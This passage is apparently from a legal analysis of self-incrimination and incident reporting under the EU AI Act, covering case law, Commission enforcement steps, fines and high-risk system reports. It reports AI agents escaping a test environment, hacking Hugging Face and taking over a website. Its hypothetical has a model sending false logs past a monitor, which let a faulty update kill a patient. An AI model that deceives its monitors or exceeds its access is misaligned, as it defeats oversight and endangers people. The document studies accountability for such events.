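In *Commission v SGL Carbon* (2006), the Court of Justice confirmed that the protection does not extend to documents, so a company must produce them on request even when they prove the infringement. The Court disagreed with a lower court, which had treated some of SGL Carbon's disclosures as voluntary cooperation that deserved a smaller fine because it thought the company could have refused to make them.

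### Individuals in Europe

Individuals have a fuller right to silence than companies. Ernest Saunders, a former chief executive of Guinness, had to answer questions from British government inspectors about a takeover, and prosecutors later used the transcripts at his criminal trial. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights found the trial unfair. It held that the right covers neutral or factual answers as well as confessions, because prosecutors can use those answers against a defendant, for example to contradict his later testimony. The right does not cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as blood samples or documents seized under a warrant.

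The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar position in *DB v Consob* (2021). According to Lonardo's *The Veiled Irreverence of the Italian Constitutional Court*, this was the first case in which the Court had to decide whether individuals have a right to silence in administrative proceedings that may lead to a criminal penalty. Agence Europe's *EU law allows natural person accused of insider trading to remain silent* reports that Consob, Italy's stock exchange regulator, had fined a man €300,000 for insider trading and €50,000 for failing to cooperate. He had attended a hearing but declined to answer questions.

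The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that individuals may stay silent if their answers could establish liability for an offense that carries criminal penalties, or administrative penalties "of a criminal nature". But this right does not protect conduct such as refusing to appear at a hearing or using delaying tactics (CJEU, *Natural persons who are subject to an administrative investigation for insider dealing*, 2021).

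The difference between individuals and companies seldom matters for frontier models, because the AI Act fines providers, and the providers of these models are companies. It could matter under Article 73, since the Act's definition of a provider includes individuals. A self-employed programmer who sold a recruitment tool would have to report a serious incident. If the possible fine counted as criminal in nature, the programmer could claim a right to silence that a company selling the same tool would lack.

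### The root cause analysis

In the version of the skipped-test case where a patient dies, the developer has signed the European code, and its final report must explain the root causes, including any failed safeguards. The developer could argue that *Orkem* forbids compelling this kind of admission. A root cause analysis does not exist until the developer writes it, and it requires judgment about what mattered, much like the assessment that the tube maker was allowed to withhold. Article 55 also requires providers to mitigate systemic risks, so a developer that names its failed mitigations is describing how it performed a duty that the Commission may accuse it of breaching. The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models only if it acted intentionally or negligently, and an explanation of why managers skipped a test could prove intent or negligence.

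The Commission could answer that a safeguard can fail without any infringement, since the Act anticipates that serious incidents can happen despite a provider's efforts. In the tube case, meeting to fix prices was itself the offense, so a company that stated the purpose of the meeting would have confessed. A developer that says its monitoring program accepted false logs because it never compared them with a second source is describing how the software worked, and could still argue that the design was reasonable when it was chosen. The courts also limited the right to silence so that the Commission could enforce competition law, and the need for information is at least as strong when an unexplained fault could kill another patient.

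The Commission's argument is stronger for technical findings, and the developer's is stronger for motives and legal conclusions. A court might therefore go through the analysis sentence by sentence, as the Court of First Instance went through the Commission's questions. The table applies the competition cases to sentences the developer might have to write, but its answers are predictions because those cases concerned different duties.

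| Possible sentence | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The model sent false logs from March 3 to March 9." | Must disclose | Fact |
| "No outside expert tested the model before our staff used it." | Must disclose | Fact, although it helps to prove a violation |
| "The false logs allowed a faulty update to reach the hospital." | Probably must disclose | Engineers can trace the sequence, though it takes some judgment |
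| "An outside test would have caught the deception." | Unclear | An opinion about something that never happened |
| "Managers skipped the test to meet the launch date." | Could probably withhold | States a motive and may prove intent or negligence |
| "Our safeguards fell short of Article 55." | Could withhold | Admits an infringement |

The right to withhold the fifth sentence may give the developer little protection in practice. If a manager wrote in an email that the team should skip the test and launch on Friday, the Commission can demand the email. Under the code, signatories are also expected to record the reasons for any departure from their own safety frameworks. Once written, that record is an existing document, and the Commission can probably obtain it even though the company could have refused to write the same words in answer to a question. The company might reply that the record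 was itself compelled. A possible answer, from the treatise that the U.S. Supreme Court cited in *Shapiro*, is that the duty to keep the record came before the violation, but European courts need not follow this American reasoning.

### A duty that applies before any investigation

*Orkem*, the tube case and *DB v Consob* all involved questions from an authority that was already investigating. None decided whether the same limits apply to a law that requires every provider to report serious incidents without being asked. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models is only months old, so courts have had little opportunity to consider the question under the AI Act.

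An earlier judgment, *Otto v Postbank* (1993), reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, can support either side. The Court of Justice described the protection as a right not to give certain answers "in the course of a procedure initiated by the Commission". Read literally, this gives a developer no protection when it files an incident report, because the Commission has not yet opened a procedure. But the Court also held that if a company had to make an admission in a private lawsuit, the Commission could not use it as evidence of an infringement. By analogy, a developer might have to write a complete report but could later object if the Commission relied on its admissions to impose a fine, much like use immunity. The analogy is imperfect because the report is compulsory under public law, whereas the admission in *Otto* would have been made in a private lawsuit.

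A standing duty also gives the developer less opportunity to test its rights. The tube maker received specific questions, refused to answer some, and challenged the Commission's formal decision in court. The Commission had threatened it with a penalty of 1,000 ecus, the forerunner of the euro, for each day of delay. The case took two years and seven months. A signatory to the code has 60 days after resolving an incident to file its final report, and there may be no decision for it to challenge. It must judge for itself what it may omit, and risks a penalty for incomplete reporting if a court later disagrees.

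Refusing to file anything would be much harder to defend. The Court of First Instance annulled only some of the Commission's questions, and the tube maker had to answer the rest. A developer that relies on *Orkem* should therefore give the dates, events and technical findings, and state which explanation it has withheld and why. Leaving the explanation out without comment could look like concealment, although stating the objection shows the AI Office where to look.

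For high-risk systems, the right to silence may also depend on national law. According to the Lexploria text of *Otto*, national rules generally govern proceedings before national authorities, and their protections may differ from those in Commission proceedings as long as they respect EU law. A provider that reports under Article 73 might therefore have a stronger right to silence in one member state than in another.

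### Whether signing the code matters

The Commission could argue that nobody compels a signatory to write a root cause analysis. Article 55 requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to report "relevant information" about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, but the detailed list of what to report comes from a code that providers choose to sign. A signatory that objects to the list could leave the code and show compliance in another way. Any admission in the analysis would therefore be voluntary, and the right against compelled admissions would not apply.

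The choice to sign the code is less free than this suggests, because a provider that doesn't sign must still report and must persuade the AI Office that its own method is adequate. The U.S. Supreme Court once accepted a similar argument, that gamblers could not object to registering because they could stop gambling. It rejected that reasoning in *Marchetti*, because almost anyone who broke a law could then be said to have given up the privilege by choosing to break it. Signing a code is more deliberate than placing a bet, but it falls well short of agreeing to confess to future infringements.

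Signing the code probably weakens the developer's claim but doesn't defeat it. A signatory that withholds the reason for the skipped test departs from the code, and the AI Office may then doubt whether the report satisfies Article 55. If the Commission then formally demanded the explanation under threat of a fine, the compulsion would come from the Act itself. The developer would be in much the same position as the tube maker, with a specific question that it could refuse to answer and challenge in court.

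## European general-purpose models: from incident report to Commission fine

Developers report serious incidents with general-purpose models to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and the Commission has been able to fine those developers since August 2, 2026. Neither the AI Act nor its procedural rules require the Commission to separate the staff who read incident reports from the staff who build cases. Separating them would also be hard in a small office. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, and according to Fortune (2026) the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

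In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) treats serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights, as reportable because they may have implications for two other duties in Article 55: mitigating systemic risks and protecting the model's cybersecurity. A report of such a breach therefore shows the AI Office which duties to check for violations. The code leaves open whether a cyberattack is reportable when none of the four harms in the Act's definition has followed. The AI Office thinks it is, but the guidelines cannot enlarge a definition in the Act, and a court might disagree.

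### From the report to the fine

In one version of the skipped-test case, false logs let a faulty update reach a hospital and a patient dies. The developer has signed the code of practice, so it files an initial report within 10 days. The AI Office will probably respond by arranging a conversation. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and adds that it may use its formal powers where dialogue is not sufficient. The rules don't guarantee that these conversations will be kept out of a later case. If an engineer mentions at a meeting that no outside expert tested the model, the Commission may follow up on the remark.

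The Commission can next send a formal request for information under Article 91. It may ask for the documentation the Act requires the provider to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the enforcement system and notes that a provider risks a fine if it fails to respond or gives incomplete or misleading information. In the hospital case, the Commission might ask for the outside tester's contract and results, and the developer has neither. Under the *Orkem* rule, the developer could perhaps decline to explain why, but it would still have to say that the documents do not exist.

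Under Article 92, the Commission can test the model if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or if its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts issues an alert about systemic risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows evaluators to receive the source code, the model's weights and everything the developer's own employees can access. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do.

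The Commission could therefore run the test that the developer skipped. If the test exposed the deception within a day, the Commission would have good evidence that an outside test would have caught it, even if the developer didn't admit this in its root cause analysis. Use immunity would not exclude this evidence, because it comes from the model and not from the report. Derivative-use immunity might exclude it, but the Act provides neither kind of immunity.

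Article 93 lets the Commission request measures that reduce the danger, and to have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The provider can offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. Unlike a fine, these measures do not require proof of intent or negligence, and taking them does not stop the Commission from seeking a fine.

A fine under Article 101 requires formal proceedings. The European Commission's implementing regulation, in force since August 10, 2026, sets out how they run:

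1. The Commission opens proceedings. It may already have used all the powers described above, because Article 5 of the regulation makes them available beforehand.
2. It sends the provider its preliminary findings, and only then can the provider ask to see the file.
3. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission may extend the deadline if the provider gives good reasons.
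4. The Commission imposes a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, or closes the case by a decision.

This order puts the developer at a disadvantage. By the time it reads the case against it, it may have filed an initial report, several updates and a final report, and answered at least one request for information, all without knowing what the Commission suspected. If the Commission relies on a careless sentence from the first report in its preliminary findings, the developer can only explain the sentence, because it cannot withdraw it.

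The Commission can also act before it opens proceedings. Article 5(3) allows it to order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the Act covers. The order must rest on a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning the evidence points to a breach at first sight. An initial incident report that described both a death and a missing safeguard could supply that evidence.

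The Commission may reopen a closed case if, for example, its decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. A developer that leaves the missing test out of its report could win a favorable decision and lose it later if the Commission discovers the omission.

Under Article 10 of the regulation, the Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct, or five years after it stops if the conduct is continuing. Suppose the developer put the untested model into use on March 1, 2027. If that counts as a single act, the Commission has until March 1, 2032. But each investigative step, including a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five-year period. A request sent on June 1, 2030, would extend the deadline to June 1, 2035. The overall limit is 10 years, in this case March 1, 2037, plus any time the matter spends before the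 Court of Justice.

Filing an incident report does not restart the five-year limitation period, because only the Commission's actions do. The report may still affect when the period starts, by showing when the conduct began and whether it has ended. The Commission might argue that the developer's breach continued for as long as its staff used the untested model. On that view, the five years would begin only when the developer ran the test or stopped using the model.

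### What the no-admission statement covers

The Commission's November 2025 form for these reports comes with an assurance that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal doubts whether this assurance will hold in practice. It compares the reports to data breach notifications under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, where a notification "does not automatically lead to sanctions". This comparison offers very little reassurance, because a sanction can still follow a report.

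The assurance has some value, since a cautious company might otherwise fear that filing a report would look like a confession. But it does not protect the report's contents. For example, if a developer writes that no outside expert tested the model, the Commission can compare that statement with the published safety framework in which the developer promised such a test.

It is unclear whether the assurance covers an explicit admission of fault in a root cause analysis, such as "we should have tested the model". The developer could argue that the assurance covers the whole report, including its conclusions. The Commission could reply that it covers only the act of filing and that the developer chose its own words. It is also unclear whether the assurance extends to what the developer later tells the AI Office in a meeting or in response to a formal request.

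The form has modest legal weight. Digital Policy Alert describes it as a way to demonstrate compliance with the reporting duty in Article 55. According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), the Commission's stated aims were to make reporting consistent and transparent and to help providers meet their commitments under the code. Neither aim concerns penalties. Because the Commission's power to fine comes from the Act, the Commission cannot give it up by adding a sentence to the form.

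The assurance could still help a developer in court. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may limit its own discretion by publishing rules of practice, and that it may not depart from them in a particular case without good reasons. A developer could use this reasoning to object if the Commission treated the filing as a confession, but not to obtain immunity, because the Commission has never announced any.

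The wording seems to come from the code of practice, whose recitals make the same point about serious incident reporting. Those recitals record what the signatories recognize, so they are weak evidence of a promise by the Commission. The code is more specific about secrecy. Its safety chapter (European Commission, 2025) provides that the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the Act will apply to information sent to the AI Office.

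### Whether the Commission may use a report for another purpose

European competition law has a rule that could have been a model for stronger protection in the AI Act. Under Article 28 of Regulation 1/2003, the Commission may use information it obtains through its investigative powers only for the purpose for which it was collected. If the AI Act had a similar rule for incident reports, a developer could argue that it reported a death so that the AI Office could prevent another, and that a fine is a different purpose.

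Nothing in the Act prevents the Commission from using an incident report against the developer that filed it, although several provisions restrict how people handle information.

| Provision | What it restricts | Effect on the Commission's own use of a report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 78 | Disclosure of confidential information, and the collection and storage of unnecessary data | Probably none while the Commission is still assessing compliance |
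| Implementing regulation, Article 8(5) | What an accused provider may see in the file | None, and it preserves the use of information "necessary to prove an infringement" |
| Implementing regulation, Article 8(10) | What people may do with documents they obtained through access to the file | None |
| Implementing regulation, Article 9 | Disclosure of business secrets and other confidential information | None |

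Article 78 comes closest to limiting the purposes for which authorities may use an incident report. It requires them to request only strictly necessary data and to delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. A developer could argue that the AI Office should therefore delete a report after the incident is over. The Commission could answer, with good reason, that the AI Office still needs the report because the Act also makes it responsible for monitoring compliance. Article 78 itself lists investigations among the interests that confidentiality is meant to protect, and a duty to keep a report from outsiders does not by itself bar the AI Office from acting on it.

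Article 8(5) denies the accused provider access to internal and confidential documents, and a clause in it makes clear that this secrecy does not stop the Commission from disclosing and using what it needs to prove its case. The Commission's freedom to rely on incident reports does not come from this clause, though the clause is easy to misread as a new power. The clause would have been a natural place to limit that freedom, but the Commission affirmed it instead.

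The purpose limit in Article 8(10) protects a company that supplies records about another company's model, not the model's developer. If the company that runs the hospital's software gives the Commission its own records of the faulty update, the developer's outside lawyers may read them to prepare a defense, but may use them only in that case or in related proceedings under the Act. If the software company supplied the records voluntarily, Article 9(2) treats it as having agreed to this access. The Commission is under no similar restriction, so it may open a second case if the records show that the software company also provides a general-purpose model and has broken the Act.

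A company with something to hide might prefer to wait for a formal request. A company that volunteers documents accepts that others may read them, and it probably cannot claim later that the Commission compelled any admission in them. If it waits for a request, it can at least object to particular questions. However, a developer is not allowed to delay a mandatory incident report in the hope of receiving a formal request.

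Copying the competition rule would help the developer only slightly. The Commission requests information under Article 91 to assess compliance, and a fine for non-compliance is plainly within that purpose. The rule would matter more for incident reports, which also serve to warn of danger. Even then, the Court of Justice held in *Dow Benelux* (1989) that the Commission may open a new investigation to check evidence of another infringement that it found by chance. By analogy, the AI Office could not put the incident report in evidence, but it could read it, notice the missing test and demand the testing records. The developer would have roughly use immunity, with no protection for derivative evidence.

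### What good faith earns

Good faith helps a developer mainly through its participation in the code of practice. Article 101 directs the Commission, when it sets a fine, to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and to take account of commitments the provider made in a code of practice or offered under Article 93. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, notes that adherence to a code may be a mitigating factor in fines.

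Article 99, which covers fines for high-risk systems, lists self-reporting as a mitigating factor, but Article 101, which covers fines for general-purpose models, does not. The Commission could still reduce a general-purpose provider's fine for an honest report, since fines must be proportionate and a prompt report may shorten the infringement. But no provision entitles a developer to a lower fine for admitting that it skipped a test, and the Commission has not published a scale of reductions like the one it offers cartel members who confess.

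The Commission does use the words "good faith" about signatories, but in a narrower sense. Its *General FAQ* says that if signatories do not fully implement the code immediately after signing, the AI Office will not necessarily consider them to have broken their commitments, but will consider them to be acting in good faith and help them comply. This leniency was meant for companies that needed time, for example to install new cybersecurity measures. It would not naturally cover a company that skipped a working test program to meet a launch date.

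The advantage of signing the code has also shrunk. In July 2025, lawyers at William Fry questioned how voluntary the code was, since the AI Office would support signatories that fell short of full compliance. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports their criticism and adds that the protected grace period ran until August 2, 2026. The Commission can now fine both signatories and non-signatories.

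Signing the code still changes how the AI Office supervises a company. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the code. A provider that has not signed must report the measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models throughout their lifecycle, because the AI Office knows less about how the provider works.

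Signatories have promised a detailed account of every serious incident, including failed safeguards and near misses. Non-signatories can file a shorter report under Article 55, but the AI Office is more likely to ask them follow-up questions. Signing is therefore probably better for a developer with a clean record, while one with much to hide might prefer to answer only what the AI Office asks. However, refusing to sign is likely to prompt the questions that such a developer wants to avoid.

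The European Commission says a signatory may withdraw from the code at any time. Leaving after an incident would achieve little, because the developer would still have to report under the Act and the Commission could still demand the records the developer created as a signatory.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The new powers took effect during a series of incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed the three cases of unauthorized access it had found in its test transcripts. Both companies had signed the code, and on July 31 Foo reported for Reuters that the Commission was in talks with them (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

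The Commission made its first formal move within weeks. By August 26, it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation and quoted a spokesman as saying they mostly concerned safety and copyright.

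According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said some developers received no request because they had been talking closely with officials in recent months.

On October 14, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to the summary of that report in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen confirmed in a speech that the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used, but did not name the companies. A developer that had skipped external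 evaluation would find that question particularly hard to answer.

These events show that voluntary disclosure does not prevent a formal inquiry, but they do not show that reporting caused the investigations. OpenAI had notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face hack but had also announced it publicly, so the Commission would have learned of it anyway.

Another alleged incident involving OpenAI shows the risk of staying silent. In September, independent security researchers alleged that the company's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a vulnerability there. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the allegation and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve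 public information. Euractiv inferred that the company may be reading the duty to report serious incidents fairly narrowly, and noted that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

News accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which thousands of its agents allegedly took control of a German website in May. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reported on September 7 that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the website incident. The spokesman quoted in the earlier article may have meant the report on Hugging Face.

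The timing of these incidents could affect whether the Commission can fine anyone for them. In its guidelines, the European Commission committed to using fines from August 2, 2026, against providers not fully compliant on that date. A company that corrected a safety lapse in July might argue that it was compliant by August 2, but that argument would be weaker for a company that should have reported an incident in May and still had not done so in August, because its failure to report was continuing.

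The Commission can also learn of an unreported incident in other ways. The AI Office runs an online tool that lets people who work with AI providers report possible violations in confidence (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Companies that build products on another provider's model can complain through a separate channel. An engineer who knew about the skipped test could use the whistleblower tool, and the developer would then face questions about both the test and its failure to report the incident.

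It is unsettled whether the Act covers incidents during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exemption covers the summer's incidents. The code, however, applies its reporting commitment to a model's entire life, including before release. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Herbosch is a member of the Scientific Panel, which held a special meeting on October 9 about models escaping control.

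If the exemption applies, OpenAI had no duty to tell the AI Office about the incident. Its notice would be harder to use as proof of a breach, because the duty to mitigate systemic risks would not have covered the test either. But the Commission could still use the notice to ask whether the same weak safeguards protect models already on sale, which are clearly within the Act.

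## European high-risk systems: reports to national authorities

Article 73 of the AI Act applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, so training a powerful model does not by itself make a developer subject to it. A frontier developer becomes subject to it by selling a system for a use the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, or as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a toy.

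General-purpose assistants are harder to classify, because an employer can ask one to rank résumés whether or not the developer intended that. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission's draft guidelines would classify a system by how its provider positions it in practice. Banning high-risk uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the documentation or marketing made those uses feasible and foreseeable. The provider would have to exclude them "clearly, concretely and coherently" in all its materials.

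A customer that adapts a general-purpose system for recruitment may itself become the provider and have to file the report, but the developer can still be exposed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the developer, as the original provider, to give such a customer technical documentation, access for testing and information about known failure modes. This duty does not apply if the developer clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. If the customer's report traces an incident to a failure mode the developer had disclosed, the authority learns that the developer knew about it.

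### What the 2026 amendments postponed

The omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk until December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as recruitment, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. It kept the original date of August 2, 2026, for the reporting duty in Article 73, so the duty is in force but for now applies to few or no systems.

Suppose a recruitment system goes on sale in October 2026 and wrongly rejects thousands of applicants in January 2027. Its provider probably has no duty to report under Article 73. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules start only if their design changes significantly from that date on. This makes it hard to argue that Article 73 applies anyway on the grounds that the omnibus describes the delay as covering the obligations in Sections 1 to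 3 of the Act's Chapter III and that a recruitment system is on the Act's list whatever the date.

This exemption can outlast the delay. A recruitment system that goes on sale in November 2027 and never changes significantly stays outside the Act, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Frontier developers will benefit less than most companies because they replace their models often, and putting a new model into a recruitment system would probably count as a significant change.

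### Who receives the report

Under the Act's original text, reports on high-risk systems went to national market surveillance authorities, which enforce the rules for products on sale. The omnibus redirects many of a frontier developer's reports to the AI Office. For example, the provider of a recruitment system reports to the AI Office if the system runs on a model from the provider's own company or corporate group. The AI Office must then promptly send the relevant information to the authority in the state where the provider or its legal representative is based.

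National authorities still receive reports from companies that build on someone else's model. They also remain responsible for some systems regardless of who made the model, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. The authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not they act on it. The Commission can therefore learn of an incident from a customer's report and start asking about the developer's model.

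For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can inspect business premises, question staff and order a company to preserve its records before it opens an investigation. Article 75a(8) provides that information it collects under that article "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation". This gives a developer very little protection against a fine under the AI Act, since enforcing the Act is one of the Regulation's purposes, although the wording looks like the limit in competition law. The restriction may not cover incident reports, because providers file those under Article 75.

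The omnibus contains a stronger limit for very large online platforms, which must also comply with the EU's Digital Services Act. According to a recital, authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The EU could have placed a similar limit on using incident reports to impose fines.

### From the report to the authority's response

Suppose the high-risk rules are in force and a software company sells a recruitment system built on another company's model. The company commits in the system's documentation to checking for ethnic bias before every update. It skips the check once, and the updated system rejects qualified applicants from one ethnic group at employers in three countries.

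An employer that notices an incident first must immediately inform the software company, and then the authorities. In draft guidance, the European Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the company does not answer within 24 hours, the employer takes over the company's reporting duties. An authority may therefore read the employer's account before the company has written its own.

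The company reports to the authority in each country where the incident occurred, so it files three times. It must then investigate without delay, which includes assessing the risk and taking corrective action. The ban on altering the system complicates corrective action. Restoring the previous version would stop the discrimination but could destroy evidence of the cause, so the company must inform the authorities first, though it need not wait for their permission. The draft guidance also treats overwriting training data and disabling monitoring tools as alterations. If the company preserves the faulty version, an authority may be able to run the skipped check itself.

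The company must also cooperate with the authorities, and the draft guidance gives it no more than 24 hours to respond to them. If an official asks whether it ran the bias check, it has little time to consider whether *Orkem* or a national right to silence allows it to withhold anything. An incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a request carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. This fine does not cover an omission from the original report, because the report is not a reply to a request. The company therefore has more to lose by hiding the skipped check in its answer than by leaving it out of the report.

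Because the incident involves discrimination, each market surveillance authority must inform the national bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies. Under the amended Article 77, those bodies can obtain any documentation created or maintained under the Act if they need it for their work. The market surveillance authority must request it from the company if necessary. An equality body could therefore read the company's root cause analysis and use it in a discrimination case, since Article 77 does not restrict that use.

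For many systems, Article 73 requires providers to report only fundamental-rights infringements. This limit applies to medical devices, and to listed high-risk systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties. The draft guidance applies it to parts of banking, energy and water supply, and gives the example of a system that rations electricity and systematically cuts power to low-income areas. The limit spares companies from reporting the same injury or power failure twice, but the reports they must still file are the most likely to reveal a violation.

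### The disclaimer on the draft form

The draft form for Article 73 reports ends with a disclaimer that submitting the report "does not represent a conclusion" by the provider or the authority that its contents are complete or accurate, that the system failed, or that the system caused or contributed to the incident.

The wording comes from medical-device regulation. The European Commission's *Manufacturer Incident Report*, which device makers use, opens with the same administrative information section and closes with a nearly identical disclaimer. The AI form also has a field for the "manufacturer awareness date", although Article 73 places the reporting duty on providers. The disclaimer makes sense for devices because an implant maker may need weeks to find out whether the implant or the operation was at fault for a patient's injury. With the disclaimer, it can report before it knows.

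According to Medical Device Network, an earlier version of the EU's guidance on device incidents also gave manufacturers a broader assurance that reporting should not be construed as an admission of liability. The draft guidance on Article 73 has no such statement, although the Commission gave providers of general-purpose models a similar assurance.

Like that assurance, the disclaimer limits what an authority can infer from the act of filing, but not how it uses the report's contents. It also doesn't cover whether the company complied with the Act. If the recruitment company writes, "We did not run the bias check before the March update," the authority can quote that sentence in a penalty decision or use it to request the testing records.

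Other parts of the form weaken the disclaimer further. Just below it, the person submitting the report affirms that the information is correct to the best of their knowledge. The provider also gives its conclusion about root causes in the final report, and an authority could reasonably give that specific conclusion more weight than a general disclaimer. The disclaimer also protects the authority, because a provider that reports that its safeguards worked cannot later claim that the authority agreed by accepting the report.

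### The unfinished guidance

Both the form and the guidance are still drafts. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by August 2, 2025. The Commission announced the drafts on September 26, 2025, in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, and invited comments until November 7. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Commission appears not to have published one by early December.

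The draft is incomplete. Several lists of examples end in an ellipsis, and a sentence about when providers should communicate with notified bodies, which certify products, breaks off after a colon. Other parts are out of date. The draft applies Article 73 to AI in machinery, but the omnibus has since removed machinery from the Act's direct scope and required the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

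The Commission's announcement asked for comments on and examples of overlap with other reporting laws, but did not mention liability. The draft leaves much of that overlap for later, including how Article 73 relates to the GDPR's duty to report data breaches. If the recruitment system had also leaked applicants' records, the company might have to describe the same failure to both a data protection authority and a market surveillance authority, and any difference between the two accounts could become evidence.

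### How self-reporting affects a fine

The maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of turnover means whichever is higher for a large company, but whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies, including startups. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 99* shows, authorities consider a list of factors both in setting the amount and in deciding whether to impose a fine at all, so an honest report could in principle lead to no fine. The factors most relevant to a company that reports are:

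- how the authority learned of the infringement, and in particular whether and to what extent the company notified it;
- how far the company cooperated to remedy the infringement and limit its effects;
- whether the infringement was intentional or negligent;
- what the company did to reduce the harm to the people affected;
- any financial benefit from the infringement.

A mandatory incident report probably earns no credit under the first factor. The GDPR has an almost identical clause, and European data protection authorities said in 2017 guidelines that a company gets no mitigation for merely fulfilling its duty to report a data breach. If authorities read the AI Act the same way, the recruitment company would earn no credit for reporting the discrimination, because the report was mandatory. It might earn credit for volunteering that it skipped the bias check.

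That disclosure could also increase the fine. If the company explains that it skipped the check to launch on time, it gives the authority evidence of intent and financial benefit. Intent or negligence may be required for any fine. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Court of Justice required one of them for GDPR fines, although the GDPR, like the AI Act, lists them only as factors to consider. Because reporting earns no fixed discount, the company cannot calculate in advance whether a candid report will raise or lower its fine.

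The same factors apply when the AI Office fines the provider of a high-risk system. A frontier developer could therefore get credit for reporting a violation in its recruitment system. Article 101 does not expressly provide that credit for reporting a violation in the underlying model, even though the AI Office supervises both.

The company may also face several penalties for one event. Authorities must consider fines that others have already imposed for the same infringement, or under other laws for the same conduct. This should reduce the total if three countries and an equality body all act, but it does not clearly prevent any of them from imposing a penalty.

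### The penalty for not reporting

The maximum fine for failing to report depends on who enforces Article 73, because the article, unlike some related duties, is not on the Act's list of provisions that carry the 3% fine.

| Failure | Who can penalize it | Maximum fine for a large company |
|---|---|---|
| A provider does not report an incident to a national authority | The member state | Set by national law |
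| A provider does not report an incident to the AI Office | The AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| An employer does not tell the provider and the authorities about an incident it has identified | Usually the member state | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| A provider has no procedure for reporting incidents | The member state or the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| A company gives a misleading answer to a request | The member state or the AI Office | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover |

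An employer that does not disclose the discrimination can face the 3% fine, while the company that built the system may face a much smaller penalty for the same omission. A frontier developer with its own recruitment system could face a higher maximum fine than a competitor that built a similar system on a licensed model.

An authority could try to use another duty against a provider that fails to report a serious incident. Article 17 requires providers to have procedures for reporting serious incidents, and Article 16, which is on the list, requires them to comply with Article 17. This would work against a provider that had no procedure, but probably not against one that had a sound procedure and failed to follow it once.

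### What national law can add

Member states have some room to protect providers that report incidents. Article 99 leaves procedural safeguards partly to national law, so a member state could bar its authorities from using an incident report in penalty proceedings, as Germany does for data-breach notifications. The main constraint is that penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". This kind of use immunity could probably meet that standard, because an authority could still prove a violation, such as a missing bias check, from the company's testing records. A rule that canceled the penalty for anything a company reported would be much harder to defend.

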